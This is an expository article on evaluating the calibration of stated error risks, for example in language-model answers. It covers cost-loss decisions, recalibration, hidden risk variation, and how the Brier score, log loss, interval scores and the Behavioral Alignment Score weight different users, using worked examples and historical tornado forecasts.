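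Tiny errors in the stated probability can also ruin a decision. *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (Hartline, Wu and Yang, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who states a 50.01% chance of rain on half of all days and 49.99% on the rest, when it rains only on the 49.99% days. Changing every forecast to 50% would make the forecasts perfectly calibrated, so one could call them almost calibrated. Yet someone who takes an umbrella when the chance exceeds 50% will carry it on every dry day and leave it at home on every wet one. ECE reflects the problem, since it is about 0.5 here, but measures of the distance to the nearest calibrated forecast are close to zero. The paper shows that adding a little random noise to such forecasts limits the loss.

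### Estimating the loss from test data

System B uses only two stated risks, so an evaluator can estimate its swap regret by counting the errors in each group. Many probes give a slightly different number for every answer, which makes swap regret much harder to estimate. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, imagine a forecaster whose probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds and are all exactly right. In a finite sample, no two probabilities are the same, so someone with hindsight could match each one to its outcome and appear to do far better than the forecaster. The CDL calculated from the sample is always at least 1/9, however large the sample, although the true CDL is zero.

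In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) call a measure *actionable* if a low value guarantees good decisions, and *testable* if an evaluator can estimate it reliably from limited data. ECE is actionable, because a cost-loss user's swap regret is never more than ECE × L, but it is not testable in general. They also prove that a recalibration method can guarantee an ECE close to zero only if it produces few distinct probabilities.

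Rossellini and colleagues' alternative, *cutoff calibration error*, is the largest difference between the expected and actual number of events in any range of stated risks, divided by the total number of cases. System B predicts 120 errors among the flagged answers but makes 80, a difference of 40 in 1,000 cases, so its cutoff error is 0.04. The measure is testable because it pools cases with similar probabilities, but it limits only the savings from changes that preserve the order of the stated risks. Under such a change, a user who reviews answers at one stated risk must also review answers at every higher one. Rossellini and colleagues think this is reasonable, since nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain was between 20% and 50%.

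Bairaktari and colleagues object that order-preserving changes capture only a general upward or downward bias and miss overconfidence. System B is a counterexample to the claim about overconfidence, because its stated risks are too extreme at both ends and can be corrected without changing their order. Allowing only order-preserving changes is a more serious limitation when error rates rise and fall as the stated risk increases. In their experiments with such forecasts, cutoff error no longer tracked swap regret.

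Soft-binned CDL assumes that users round each probability to a coarse grid before acting. It puts an upper limit on how much they could gain from any change of action. Its sampling error shrinks almost in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, so halving the error takes about four times as much data, compared with eight times for a version of ECE that offers the same protection. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) presents another measure, rankECE, as both testable and actionable.

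These guarantees are weak for people who face rare, serious errors. A user with a ratio of 0.02 can review every answer at a loss of 0.02L each, so a guarantee that miscalibration adds at most 0.04L doesn't help them. Rounding makes this worse because, with 1,000 cases, a suitable grid has steps of at least three percentage points, which is too coarse to separate 1% from 2.5%. An evaluator who knows the user's ratio should calculate the loss at that ratio instead of relying on a worst case over all users.

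The theory does help with choosing a recalibration method. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, under every proper scoring rule, two standard methods perform nearly as well as the best correction in a broad family. One is isotonic regression, the method Dimitriadis and colleagues use for reliability diagrams, which merges neighbouring groups. The other sorts predictions into groups of equal size and gives each group its observed error rate. Rossellini and colleagues also derive a guarantee for isotonic regression, but they construct a case in which Platt scaling, a popular method that fits a single S-shaped curve, leaves the cutoff error high even with unlimited data.

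### What recalibration does for System B

Recalibrating System B removes all the swap regret in the table above. The user at 0.5 sees a risk of 40% instead of 60%, stops reviewing the flagged answers and goes from a value of −0.40 to 0. The user at 0.02 sees 2.5% instead of 1%, starts reviewing the other 800 answers and goes from −0.22 to 0. The user at 0.1 takes the same actions as before and keeps a value of 0.67.

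But recalibration cannot get the user at 0.02 above 0. Both recalibrated risks are higher than 2%, so this user reviews every answer, as they would have done without any forecast. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that no user can do better with the stated risk alone than by acting on recalibrated probabilities at the usual threshold, so adjusting the numbers in some other way will not help.

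They also show that users can often get the same result by keeping the original probabilities and changing their threshold. The user with a threshold of 0.5 could instead review only answers with a stated risk above 0.6. Choosing the new threshold takes the same past data as recalibration, and every user has to do it, whereas a developer can recalibrate once for everyone.

### Hidden variation in risk

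The 2.5% error rate is an average over 800 answers. Suppose that 400 of them have a 5% risk of error and the other 400 have none. System B gives all 800 the same label, so recalibration cannot separate the two groups. A second signal that did separate them would let the user at 0.02 release the 400 risk-free answers. This user would then review 600 answers instead of 1,000 and miss no errors, which gives a value of 0.44.

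Statisticians measure this kind of hidden variation by the *grouping loss*, the average variance of the true risks among cases with the same stated risk. The true risks of the 800 answers are all 0.025 away from their average, so their variance is 0.025², or 0.000625. If the flagged answers all have the same risk, the grouping loss over all 1,000 answers is 0.0005. System B's reliability error is 0.0082, about 16 times as large, so someone trying to improve the Brier score would work on calibration first. But for the user at 0.02, recalibration saves the equivalent of 200 reviews, and separating the two hidden groups saves another 400.

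Hidden variation causes this user such a large loss because the recalibrated risk of 2.5% is close to their threshold of 2%. The user with a threshold of 10% would gain nothing from the second signal, since 0% and 5% are both below it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that hidden variation usually causes more loss than miscalibration when the recalibrated risk is near C/L, while miscalibration usually causes more when the risk is far from C/L, provided that it changes the decision at all.

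They also derive limits on the loss, because the same variance can do different amounts of harm depending on how the risks are distributed. If g is the grouping loss within a group and c is the group's recalibrated risk, hidden variation costs at most

½ × (√(g + (c − C/L)²) − |c − C/L|) × L

per answer. For the 800 answers and the user at 0.02, this is 0.01025L, and the actual loss is 0.01L, so the example is close to the worst case. The lower limit is zero here, because other distributions with the same variance would leave every risk on the same side of the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use the midpoint of the two limits as their estimate, which would be only about half the true loss in this case.

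The idea of a "true risk" needs some care when the event is an AI error, because once a model has answered a factual question, the answer is already right or wrong. Someone who knew the subject could rate its risk at 0% or 100%, so almost any group of answers contains hidden variation in risk in principle. In practice, this variation matters only to the extent that a signal could detect it for less than the cost of reviewing the answers.

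### Tests on text classifiers and language models

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their estimates on a platform's decision about which posts to treat as hate speech. They applied six existing text classifiers to 14 datasets, with eleven thresholds from 1% to 99%, and compared nine ways of improving the classifiers' decisions. These included five recalibration methods and options that take more resources, such as retraining the classifier's last layer or training a second model on top of it.

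Their estimate of the loss from miscalibration predicted the actual gain from isotonic regression with an r² of 0.88. (An r² of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship.) ECE and three similar measures predicted the gain from every recalibration method very poorly, because they don't account for the threshold. When the researchers added their estimate of the loss from hidden variation, the total predicted the gain from retraining with an r² of 0.83. Calibration errors, the Brier score and the area under the ROC curve each predicted that gain with an r² of 0.2 or less.

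None of the other four recalibration methods beat isotonic regression, which was also at least ten times as fast. Retraining and adding a second model brought larger gains, but one type of second model took about ten million times as much computing time. Dividing the posts into regions with different error rates and recalibrating each region separately was a compromise that needed less computing but gained less. The experiments tested classifiers that labelled posts, so the gains may be a different size for language models estimating the risk of their own answers.

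In an earlier study, *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) found that good overall calibration can hide large errors in a language model's confidence about particular groups. They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured its confidence by how often its repeated answers agreed. Across all the people, confidence was close to the share of correct answers. It was also fairly accurate for Americans and French people, but badly wrong for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Calibration was worse for obscure people than for famous ones.

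The estimated grouping loss in this test was only about a sixth of the calibration loss, so the average can be small even when the failure for one nationality is large. The estimate is a lower bound because it includes only the variation that the researchers' subgroups could detect. The researchers recalibrated each subgroup separately, defining the subgroups either by known features, such as nationality, or by groups that a decision tree found in the model's internal representation of the question. This improved both the Brier score and the grouping loss.

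Computer scientists call the general goal *multicalibration*, which requires calibration within each of many overlapping groups as well as overall. Gopalan and Hu point out that the choice of groups depends on the available data and computing power. Very small groups contain too few errors for a reliable estimate, so an evaluator cannot keep dividing the cases until no variation remains.

### Expected and actual costs

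Miscalibration can make users wrong about the losses their decisions will lead to, even when it doesn't change those decisions. A forecast has *decision calibration* for a user if the loss it leads them to expect equals the loss they incur. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) describes this as giving loss estimates that the decision maker cannot statistically distinguish from the true losses.

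System B's user at 0.1 has no swap regret but expects costs equal to 280 reviews and actually pays the equivalent of 400, because 20 errors get through instead of eight. Recalibration would not change what this user reviews, but it would help them set a realistic budget or decide how much insurance to buy. A user who reviews everything knows the cost exactly, even if the forecast is useless. An evaluation therefore has to consider decision calibration together with the cost itself.

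In *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, Raeth and Ludwig applied this approach to ArchesWeatherGen, an AI weather model, and ECMWF's conventional ensemble. Each produced 50 forecasts for every occasion in 2021, up to 15 days ahead. They invented cost functions for three types of European decision maker and varied them to represent different users. They assumed that each user chose the action with the lowest expected cost, then compared that expected cost with the cost the user would have incurred.

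The first decision was whether to protect crops from frost. The two models had similar standard scores for temperature forecasts 15 days ahead, but which model was better for this decision depended on the crop. For hardy crops, which die only at lower temperatures, the AI model's gap between expected and actual cost was up to 19% smaller than the other model's, and its actual costs were up to 15% lower. For sensitive crops, its gap was up to 15% larger and its actual costs were up to 11% higher.

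For heat protection ten days ahead, the AI model had a gap up to 18% smaller and costs up to 9% lower when the danger began at high temperatures. The advantage was larger in the Mediterranean than in central Europe. The third decision was how much electricity a wind farm should promise to deliver, with a penalty for falling short. The models differed little, and at some lead times the one with the smaller gap had the higher actual cost. Raeth and Ludwig suggest that the results were closer to those from standard scores because this decision depends on the whole range of wind speeds rather than a narrow range around one threshold.

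The study is good evidence that one overall score is not enough to pick the best model for every decision, but it does not isolate the effect of calibration. Raeth and Ludwig calculated the gap between expected and actual loss for each forecast separately, so even a perfectly calibrated forecast has a positive average gap. If a user releases an answer with a true risk of 10%, they expect to lose 0.1L but actually lose either nothing or L, and the average gap is 0.18L. Better separation of high-risk from low-risk cases can therefore reduce the gap, as can better calibration. The largest percentages are also the extremes from many combinations of settings, and the researchers compared each model with a different reconstruction of the actual weather.

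### Choosing what to do

A user with records of past answers can decide between recalibration, a better signal and ignoring the stated risks as follows.

1. Divide the records in two, keeping related cases together. Use one part to recalibrate and the other to measure the results.
2. Calculate the user's expense under the better base-rate policy, with the stated risks at face value and with the recalibrated risks.
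3. If recalibration clearly lowers the expense to below that of the base-rate policy, recalibrate. If it does not change any actions, it is useful only for predicting costs.
4. If the recalibrated risks save little, or if many answers have a recalibrated risk near C/L, look for hidden variation. Compare error rates by subject, type of task or a second signal, such as agreement among repeated answers. A difference helps this user only if it puts some answers above C/L and others below it.
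5. If no affordable signal does this, ignore the stated risks and follow the cheaper base-rate policy.

The table applies these steps to System B and to the version that states 3% for the flagged answers and 2% for the rest. The second signal separates the answers with a 5% risk from those with no risk.

| System and cost-loss ratio | Value at face value | Value after recalibration | Value with second signal added | Best choice |
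|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, 0.02 | −0.22 | 0 | 0.44 | Add the signal, and review everything until it is ready |
| B, 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Use the stated risks as they are |
| B, 0.5 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 | Ignore the stated risks and release everything |
| Version stating 3% and 2%, 0.05 | −1.11 | 0.44 | 0.44 | Recalibrate |

The second signal also costs money to run. For the user at 0.02, it saves 400 reviews and has to run only on the 800 unflagged answers, so it is worth using if it costs less than half a review per answer. Asking a model the same question ten times may well cost less than half of a pharmacist's check, but perhaps not less than half of a clerk's quick glance.

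Small samples can make the choice uncertain. If 80 of 200 flagged answers are wrong, the 95% interval for the true error rate is about 33% to 47%, so the user with a threshold of 0.5 can stop reviewing them as long as conditions stay the same. For the other 800 answers, the interval is about 1.6% to 3.8%, so the user with a threshold of 0.02 should review them while collecting more data. If the true rate is 1.6%, reviewing them wastes 0.004L per answer, but if it is 3.8%, releasing them loses 0.018L per answer.

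## Choosing one score when costs vary or are unknown

You need to know a user's cost-loss ratio to decide whether to recalibrate a system, add a signal or ignore its stated risks. A company that releases a model to millions of people doesn't know their ratios, and neither does a researcher who ranks a dozen models on a public benchmark. Both could publish value curves, but a ranking needs one number per model. Any such number gives some users more weight than others. Several familiar scores are averages over users that differ only in their weights.

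### The Brier score as an average over users

*Regret* here is how much more a user loses than someone with a perfect forecast. We express every cost as a fraction of the loss L, so a review costs c, the cost-loss ratio. An unnecessary review has a regret of c. A missed error has a regret of 1 − c, because the user loses 1 when a perfect forecast would have led to a review costing only c.

Now imagine showing one answer, with a stated risk r, to users whose ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Those with c below r review it and the others release it. If the answer is wrong, the users who released it have regret, and the average over everyone is

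∫ᵣ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − r)²/2

If the answer is right, the users who reviewed it have regret, and the average is

∫₀ʳ c dc = r²/2

Both are half the squared error used in the Brier score, so the Brier score is twice the average regret of these users. System A's average regret is 0.0450 and System B's is 0.0378, half their Brier scores of 0.0900 and 0.0757.

The factor of two is easy to omit. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states the identity without it, although a proof in the appendix ends with it. *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* (Merkle and Steyvers) gives a general formula for proper scores that also produces half the squared error when all ratios have a weight of 1. The constant never changes a ranking, but someone who reads a Brier score as the cost per answer will overestimate that cost by a factor of two.

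Log loss, the other common proper score, is −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it does not. The same calculation produces it when each ratio c has a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)). For a wrong answer, multiplying the regret by this weight gives 1/c, and the integral of 1/c from r to 1 is −ln r. The weight is largest near 0 and 1. Ratios between 0.1% and 1% count for about as much as ratios between 1% and 10%, whereas in the Brier score they count for about a tenth as much.

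This way of looking at scores is old. In *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (1966), Shuford, Albert and Massengill wanted marking schemes under which students could maximise their expected mark only by reporting honest probabilities. Flores and colleagues credit that paper with the first integral formula for proper scores, and credit Savage (1971) with interpreting the variable of integration as a rate of exchange. In *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989), Schervish proved that one method of comparison covers every proper score and every simple choice between two actions. The philosopher Levinstein explains the result using a person who doesn't yet know what decisions they will face. They can value a probability by averaging over the good and bad decisions it might lead to, and under some natural assumptions the average is a proper score.

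So an evaluator who reports the Brier score is already measuring decision value. On this view, scoring probabilities is compatible with scoring decisions, and the evaluator chooses only how to weight the possible costs, which most do without noticing.

Accuracy belongs to the same family. For a yes/no prediction, it equals 1 minus twice the regret at c = 0.5, so it reflects only the losses of users for whom one error is exactly as bad as two reviews. Flores and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to identify which measures researchers used for yes/no classifiers in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and in 61.3% at FAccT, which is about fairness. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported the area under the ROC curve. Fewer than 15% used proper scores. Checks with a stronger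 model confirmed the pattern, but people checked only a handful of papers. The survey covers classifiers of every kind, so it is evidence of researchers' general habits rather than of how they grade AI confidence.

### An objection from medicine

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) describes surgeons deciding whether to remove lymph nodes that cancer may have reached. The cancer has spread to the nodes in 20% of patients. Removing the nodes is relatively benign, but missing the cancer leads to a recurrence. One test detects 95% of the cases and wrongly flags half of the other patients. A more specific test detects 50% of the cases and wrongly flags 5% of the other patients.

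Most surgeons would want the sensitive test. But if a positive result counts as a forecast of 100% and a negative one as 0%, its Brier score is worse, at 0.41 against 0.14 for the specific test. Replacing the 100% and 0% with the frequencies observed after each result narrows the gap to 0.139 against 0.117, but the specific test still scores better. Net benefit at a treatment threshold of 5% puts the tests in the sensible order, with 0.169 for the sensitive test and 0.098 for the specific one.

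The Brier score goes wrong in this example because it weights cost ratios evenly from 0 to 1. Per patient, the sensitive test has a regret of 0.40c + 0.01(1 − c) and the specific test 0.04c + 0.10(1 − c). The two are equal at c = 0.2, and the sensitive test is better only below that ratio. Four fifths of the Brier score's weight is above it, but the surgeons' ratio is about 5%.

Assel and colleagues criticize the Brier score for producing wrong rankings, though Flores and colleagues interpret their complaint as being that the score gives weight to ratios no clinician would find plausible. Assel and colleagues still accept the Brier score as an overall measure of predictions and use it themselves in the early stages of building a model. Van Calster and colleagues similarly class overall scores like this one as statistical measures.

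The model with the better Brier score can lead a user to the worse decision, even when each model states only one risk. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) gives an example in which the true risk is 10%, one model states 0% and another states 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.100 and 0.1125, and lower is better, so the model that states 0% ranks first. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 5% should take the precaution, but would do so only with the model that states 25%.

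Every real user of weather forecasts in Richardson's list had a cost-loss ratio of 0.125 or less, but the Brier score gives seven eighths of its weight to ratios above 0.125.

### Averaging over a plausible interval

Flores and colleagues reply that the evaluator should keep the averaging but restrict it to ratios that somebody might hold. If these run from a to b, the average regret is easy to calculate. Move every stated risk below a up to a and every one above b down to b, and compute the Brier score. Then do the same with the outcomes in place of the stated risks, so that a wrong answer becomes b and a right answer becomes a. Subtract this score from the first and divide by 2(b − a). (Their formula again leaves out the 2.)

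For ratios from 2% to 10%, System B's stated risks of 60% and 1% become 10% and 2%, the nearest values in that range. These adjusted risks have a Brier score of 0.08552, while perfect forecasts limited to the same range would score 0.08136. Dividing the difference by 0.16, twice the width of the range, gives System B an average regret of 0.026, compared with 0.054 for System A.

In the lymph node example, an interval from 5% to 20% gives the sensitive test an average regret of 0.059 and the specific test 0.093, so the sensitive test ranks first, as the surgeons want. Flores and colleagues also reran the simulated prediction models from the original paper and found that the interval score ranked nearly everything in the same order as net benefit at 5%. The simulation seems to contain an error, because the model they call well calibrated has a worse Brier score (0.17) than one that underestimates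 risk (0.15), which shouldn't happen when both models rank patients identically. The regret figures for the two tests don't depend on the simulation.

Their example with real data concerns tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. Guidelines disagree on how high a person's risk should be before they take it, with thresholds from 1.66% to 3%. The researchers trained a model to concentrate on risks around 2% and compared it with three ordinary models. Over all cost ratios, it was the worst of the four, with a Brier score of 0.0415 against 0.0263. Over the range from 1.66% to 3%, it was the best, with a score about 18% lower than the others.

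The ends of the interval can decide the result. Suppose an evaluator compares Systems A and B over ratios that start at 1%. System A has the lower average regret if the interval ends below 4%, and System B does if it ends between 4% and 10%. The systems tie if it ends at exactly 4%, but spreading the same users evenly by log odds instead, as log loss does, puts System A ahead. An evaluator who has seen the results could therefore choose an interval that makes either system win, which is a good reason to fix the interval beforehand.

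Restricting the interval also removes the reward for accuracy outside it. With an interval from 2% to 10%, stated risks of 1.9% and 0.001% score the same. Honest forecasts still get the best expected score, but some dishonest ones tie with them, so the score is proper but not *strictly* proper. A developer should not train a system on this score and then sell it to users whose cost ratios fall outside the interval.

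### The Behavioral Alignment Score

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, April 2026) proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score for language models that can decline to answer. Each user accepts an answer if the model's confidence, s, is at least their threshold, t. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −t/(1 − t) and an abstention 0, as Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests.

Spreading the thresholds evenly from 0 to 1 gives a simple formula for each answer:

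right answer: s

wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

The Behavioral Alignment Score is the average score over all answers. It cannot exceed 1, and a model that always states zero confidence scores 0, so a negative score means users would on average have done better by ignoring the model. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence s, the expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s). Its slope is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is zero only at s = p, so the model maximizes its expected score by stating the true probability that its answer is right.

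A confidence threshold of t corresponds to a cost-loss ratio of c = 1 − t. The score counts in abstentions where regret counts in errors, and converting one to the other means dividing regret by c. If R(c) is the average regret at each ratio, then

score = share of right answers − ∫₀¹ R(c)/c dc

The weight on regret is therefore 1/c, or 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as users become stricter. Log loss weights regret by 1/(c(1 − c)), which equals 1/c + 1/(1 − c). The extra 1/(1 − c) term penalizes underconfidence. If a model gives 99.9% confidence to one right answer and one wrong one, its average log loss is 3.45, the same as if it gave both 0.1%. The Behavioral Alignment Score is −2.45 in the overconfident case and about zero in the underconfident one.

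Schervish's theorem gives the Brier score and log loss a decision-theoretic derivation, although Wu and colleagues list this as something their score has and those two lack. Their score differs in what it holds fixed across users. It assumes that every user values a right answer equally and that the harm from a wrong one ranges from zero to infinity. The regret behind the Brier score instead assumes that an error is equally bad for everyone and that the burden of checking varies.

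In medical terms, the new score is the average height of a decision curve for using the model's answers. Flores and colleagues obtained the same kind of logarithm by averaging net benefit over an interval. They think such an average is hard to interpret when patients agree about the value of survival but differ over side effects. It seems more natural for a general assistant, whose users may value a good answer similarly but have very different amounts to lose from a bad one.

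The Behavioral Alignment Score also differs from the Brier score in practice because its formula includes the share of right answers. A model that is always wrong, and states a 100% risk of error every time, gets a perfect Brier score of 0. Its Behavioral Alignment Score is also 0, but the best possible score on that measure is 1. This makes the Behavioral Alignment Score better suited to choosing between models, although a high score may come from better answers or from better confidence. Hoessly recommends comparing Brier scores only within one population, and the answers of two different models are separate populations.

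### Twelve models on three tests

Wu and colleagues asked twelve models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, to answer questions and give their confidence in each answer. The questions came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (multiple-choice medical questions) and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Every model scored above zero on MedQA, from 0.39 to 0.76, and below zero on SimpleQA, from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini. Scores varied most on AIME, with 0.57 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss and −6.52 for Microsoft's Phi-4, though that test had only 60 problems.

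More accurate models usually scored higher, with some large exceptions. GPT-4o solved 11.7% of the AIME problems and scored −5.06, while Mistral Small solved only 5% and scored −1.68. The clearest contrast with older measures comes from two models on SimpleQA. (AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, measures ranking, and lower is better.)

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AURC | Behavioral Alignment Score |
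|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | 0.681 | 0.75 | −2.97 |
| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | 0.688 | 0.74 | −1.26 |

The two models perform almost equally on every measure except the new score. Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 95% to 99.9% adds only 0.049 to its calibration gap but lowers its Behavioral Alignment Score by 3.9. Log loss would also have revealed this overconfidence, and Wu and colleagues found that it correlated closely with their score across models and tests, because today's models are much more often overconfident than underconfident.

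The researchers also tried two remedies on five models. The first was to ask for three candidate answers with probabilities and keep the most likely one. This raised Llama's score on SimpleQA from −2.97 to −0.25, and it gave every model its best result among four ways of asking. The second, recalibrating on 1,000 other questions, raised Llama's score to 0.024 and cut its ECE to 0.015. In a separate test with GPT-oss, 50 questions were nearly enough for recalibration.

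Recalibration stopped Llama's confidence from misleading people, but the recalibrated confidence is hardly more useful than knowing the model's overall accuracy rate. A model that is right 19.4% of the time and always states 19.4% confidence would already score about 0.020.

### Errors stated with certainty

If a model states 100% confidence and is wrong, ln(1 − s) is minus infinity, and so is its average over any number of questions. Log loss also becomes infinite after one such mistake. Merkle and Steyvers describe a disagreement about whether this is good. Johnstone regards it as an advantage because log loss matches the interests of a gambler with logarithmic utility for wealth, who would be ruined by betting everything on a wrong answer. Selten considers it a defect because later forecasts can never repair the forecaster's average score.

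Johnstone's argument has some force for an AI agent that acts without supervision. A stated risk of zero implies that every user should go ahead, however terrible an error would be, and no number of correct answers makes that advice safe. Selten seems to be right when the goal is to rank models on a benchmark. Many models round 99.6% up to 100%, ten samples out of ten can agree on a wrong answer, and one mistake in the answer key would be enough to put the best model last. If every model gives 100% to at least one answer that is marked wrong, they all tie at minus infinity.

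Wu and colleagues avoid infinities by capping confidence at 99.99%, so a wrong answer given with certainty loses about 8.2 points. This cutoff excludes users for whom an error is as bad as more than 10,000 reviews, and it can change which system ranks higher. Suppose System B assigned zero risk to its 800 unflagged answers. It would score 0.700 with a cutoff of 99.9%, above System A's 0.670, but only 0.655 with a cutoff of 99.99%. Evaluators should choose the cutoff based on how bad an error could be for the strictest user who matters, and should publish it.

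### The same systems under different weights

The table below shows scores for System A, System B and a version of System B that states 0.01% instead of 1% for the unflagged answers. Lower scores are better except for the Behavioral Alignment Score. The last three rows give average regret as a fraction of L.

| Score | System A | System B | B stating 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0900 | 0.0757 | 0.0760 |
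| Log loss | 0.325 | 0.251 | 0.335 |
| Behavioral Alignment Score | 0.670 | 0.739 | 0.655 |
| Ratios from 1% to 2% | 0.0135 | 0.0215 | 0.0215 |
| Ratios from 2% to 10% | 0.054 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Ratios from 40% to 60% | 0.050 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

System B beats System A on all three broad scores, although users in two intervals would be better off with System A. The more extreme version of System B harms users with ratios between 0.01% and 1%, who now release the unflagged answers when they should review them. The Brier score hardly changes because these users have only about 1% of its weight. They have enough weight in log loss and the Behavioral Alignment Score to put System A ahead.

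Rankings of real forecasters can be just as sensitive to the choice of score. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten volunteers who had forecast the same 21 world events. The rank correlation between their Brier scores and their log losses was only 0.15. One forecaster, who tended to give extreme probabilities, came third on the Brier score and last on log loss. Another came sixth on the Brier score but first on a third proper score, which put most of its weight on high probabilities. The sample is small, but the result undermines the common assumption that the choice of proper score hardly matters.

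Changing the weights does not always change how models rank. Wu and colleagues rescored DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3 and GPT-4o with extra weight on high confidence thresholds. GPT-4o's score on AIME fell from −5.06 to −13.61, but the three models kept the same ranking on every test.

### Murphy diagrams

An evaluator can find out whether the weights matter by plotting average regret, up to a constant, against the cost-loss ratio. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) introduced this plot, called a *Murphy diagram*. If one system's curve is never above another's, that system is at least as good for every user and under every proper score, because each score is a weighted average of the curve. Statisticians call this *dominance*. If the curves cross, each system does better under some proper scores.

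The curves for Systems A and B cross at ratios of 2.5% and 40%. System B's curve jumps by 0.012 at 1% and by 0.040 at 60%, where users switch decisions at the wrong ratio. These jumps equal the two answer groups' contributions to its ECE of 0.052. The curves are straight between stated risks, so with real data it is enough to compare them at each stated risk and just to either side of it.

Recalibrating System B removes the jumps. Its curve then matches System A's below 2.5% and above 40% and is lower everywhere in between, so System B dominates System A. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic Risk Measures* (2019) cites a general theorem of this kind. If two forecasters each state the true probability given what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed one does better under every strictly proper score. Calibration matters here because it ensures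 that extra information gives an advantage under any choice of weights.

Dominance is rare in practice because competing systems usually know different things and are miscalibrated in different places. Delong and Wüthrich show that it is rare even among calibrated predictors. They use the Lorenz curve to plot how much of the total predicted risk belongs to the lowest-rated cases. One calibrated predictor dominates another if their Lorenz curves do not cross, but the curves almost always cross. When they cross only once, Delong and Wüthrich show that one predictor still does better under a narrower class of scores.

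*Murphy Diagrams* (2017) explains that the diagrams let an evaluator avoid defending a particular score, but may not identify a winner when somebody has to choose. Insurers apparently still find them useful, since Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, counts them among the most popular tools for checking insurance pricing models.

A Murphy diagram and a value curve describe the same decisions on different scales. Relative value divides the system's regret by that of the better base-rate policy and subtracts the result from 1. This scale suits a single user deciding whether a forecast is worth having, but it can make a small loss look large. System B's value of −0.22 at a ratio of 2% looks about half as bad as its −0.40 at 50%, but the extra expense per answer is only a fifth as large. Regret is better for adding up harm across users who would suffer similar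 losses from an error.

### What to report

A hospital or company that knows its own cost ratio should report the cost at that ratio and has little use for an average across ratios. Flores and colleagues show that if reviewers can check only a fixed number of answers, the number of errors they would catch is enough to rank systems that make the same errors.

An interval score suits a buyer who can name a range but not a single figure. The evaluator should also look at the regret curves inside that range. For the committee that put its ratio between 3.3% and 8.3%, System A's average regret is 0.053 and System B's is 0.026. The curves do not cross in that range, so System B would have the lower average regret under any weights, and the committee does not need to agree on them. If the curves did cross, the committee would have to find out which side of the crossing its patients were on.

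Reporting the full curve is most honest for a public benchmark or a general-purpose model, whose users could have almost any ratio. A leaderboard still needs a single number, and a strictly proper score is the best choice, ideally with a sentence explaining which users it favours. The Brier score is reasonable when most errors are easy to correct. Log loss or the Behavioral Alignment Score is better when an error could seriously harm some users, provided the evaluator publishes the cutoff.

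## Testing rare, severe errors and changed conditions

Safety decisions usually involve small cost-loss ratios, because a serious error is far worse than a check. If a pharmacist's review costs £5 and a dangerous dose does £5,000 of harm (invented figures), the ratio is 0.001. Log loss gives extra weight to users with very small ratios, but no score can make up for a shortage of relevant cases.

ECE is least informative about these decisions. Suppose a system assigns a 0.1% risk of error to each of 1,000 answers, and 1% of them are wrong. Its ECE is only 0.009. A user with a ratio of 0.005, for whom one error is as bad as 200 reviews, releases all the answers, expecting one error. The ten actual errors are as bad as 2,000 reviews, twice the number needed to review every answer.

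### Finley's tornado forecasts

Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts are an early example of predicting a rare, severe event. From March to May 1884, he forecast whether conditions in each of 18 US districts favoured tornadoes, usually for eight hours at a time. Murphy (1996) pooled the results in *The Finley Affair*, and CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* gives the same counts.

| Forecast | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
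|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time, with 95 mistakes. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time, with 51 mistakes. Both percentages measure accuracy, which suits only a user with a ratio of 0.5.

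Most users would weigh the two mistakes differently. A tornado followed 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts and 0.85% of his forecasts of no tornado (23 in 2,703), so users with ratios between 0.0085 and 0.28 would have gained from his forecasts. Every ratio Richardson collected from real forecast users falls within that range.

| Cost-loss ratio | Better policy without a forecast | Value of Finley's forecasts |
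|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Always protect | −0.69 |
| 0.01 | Always protect | 0.15 |
| 0.018 (the base rate) | Either | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | Never protect | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | Never protect | −0.86 |

The peak of 0.52 is Finley's Peirce skill score. Murphy thinks Peirce's formula for the average profit per forecast may be the first mathematical treatment of the economic value of weather forecasts.

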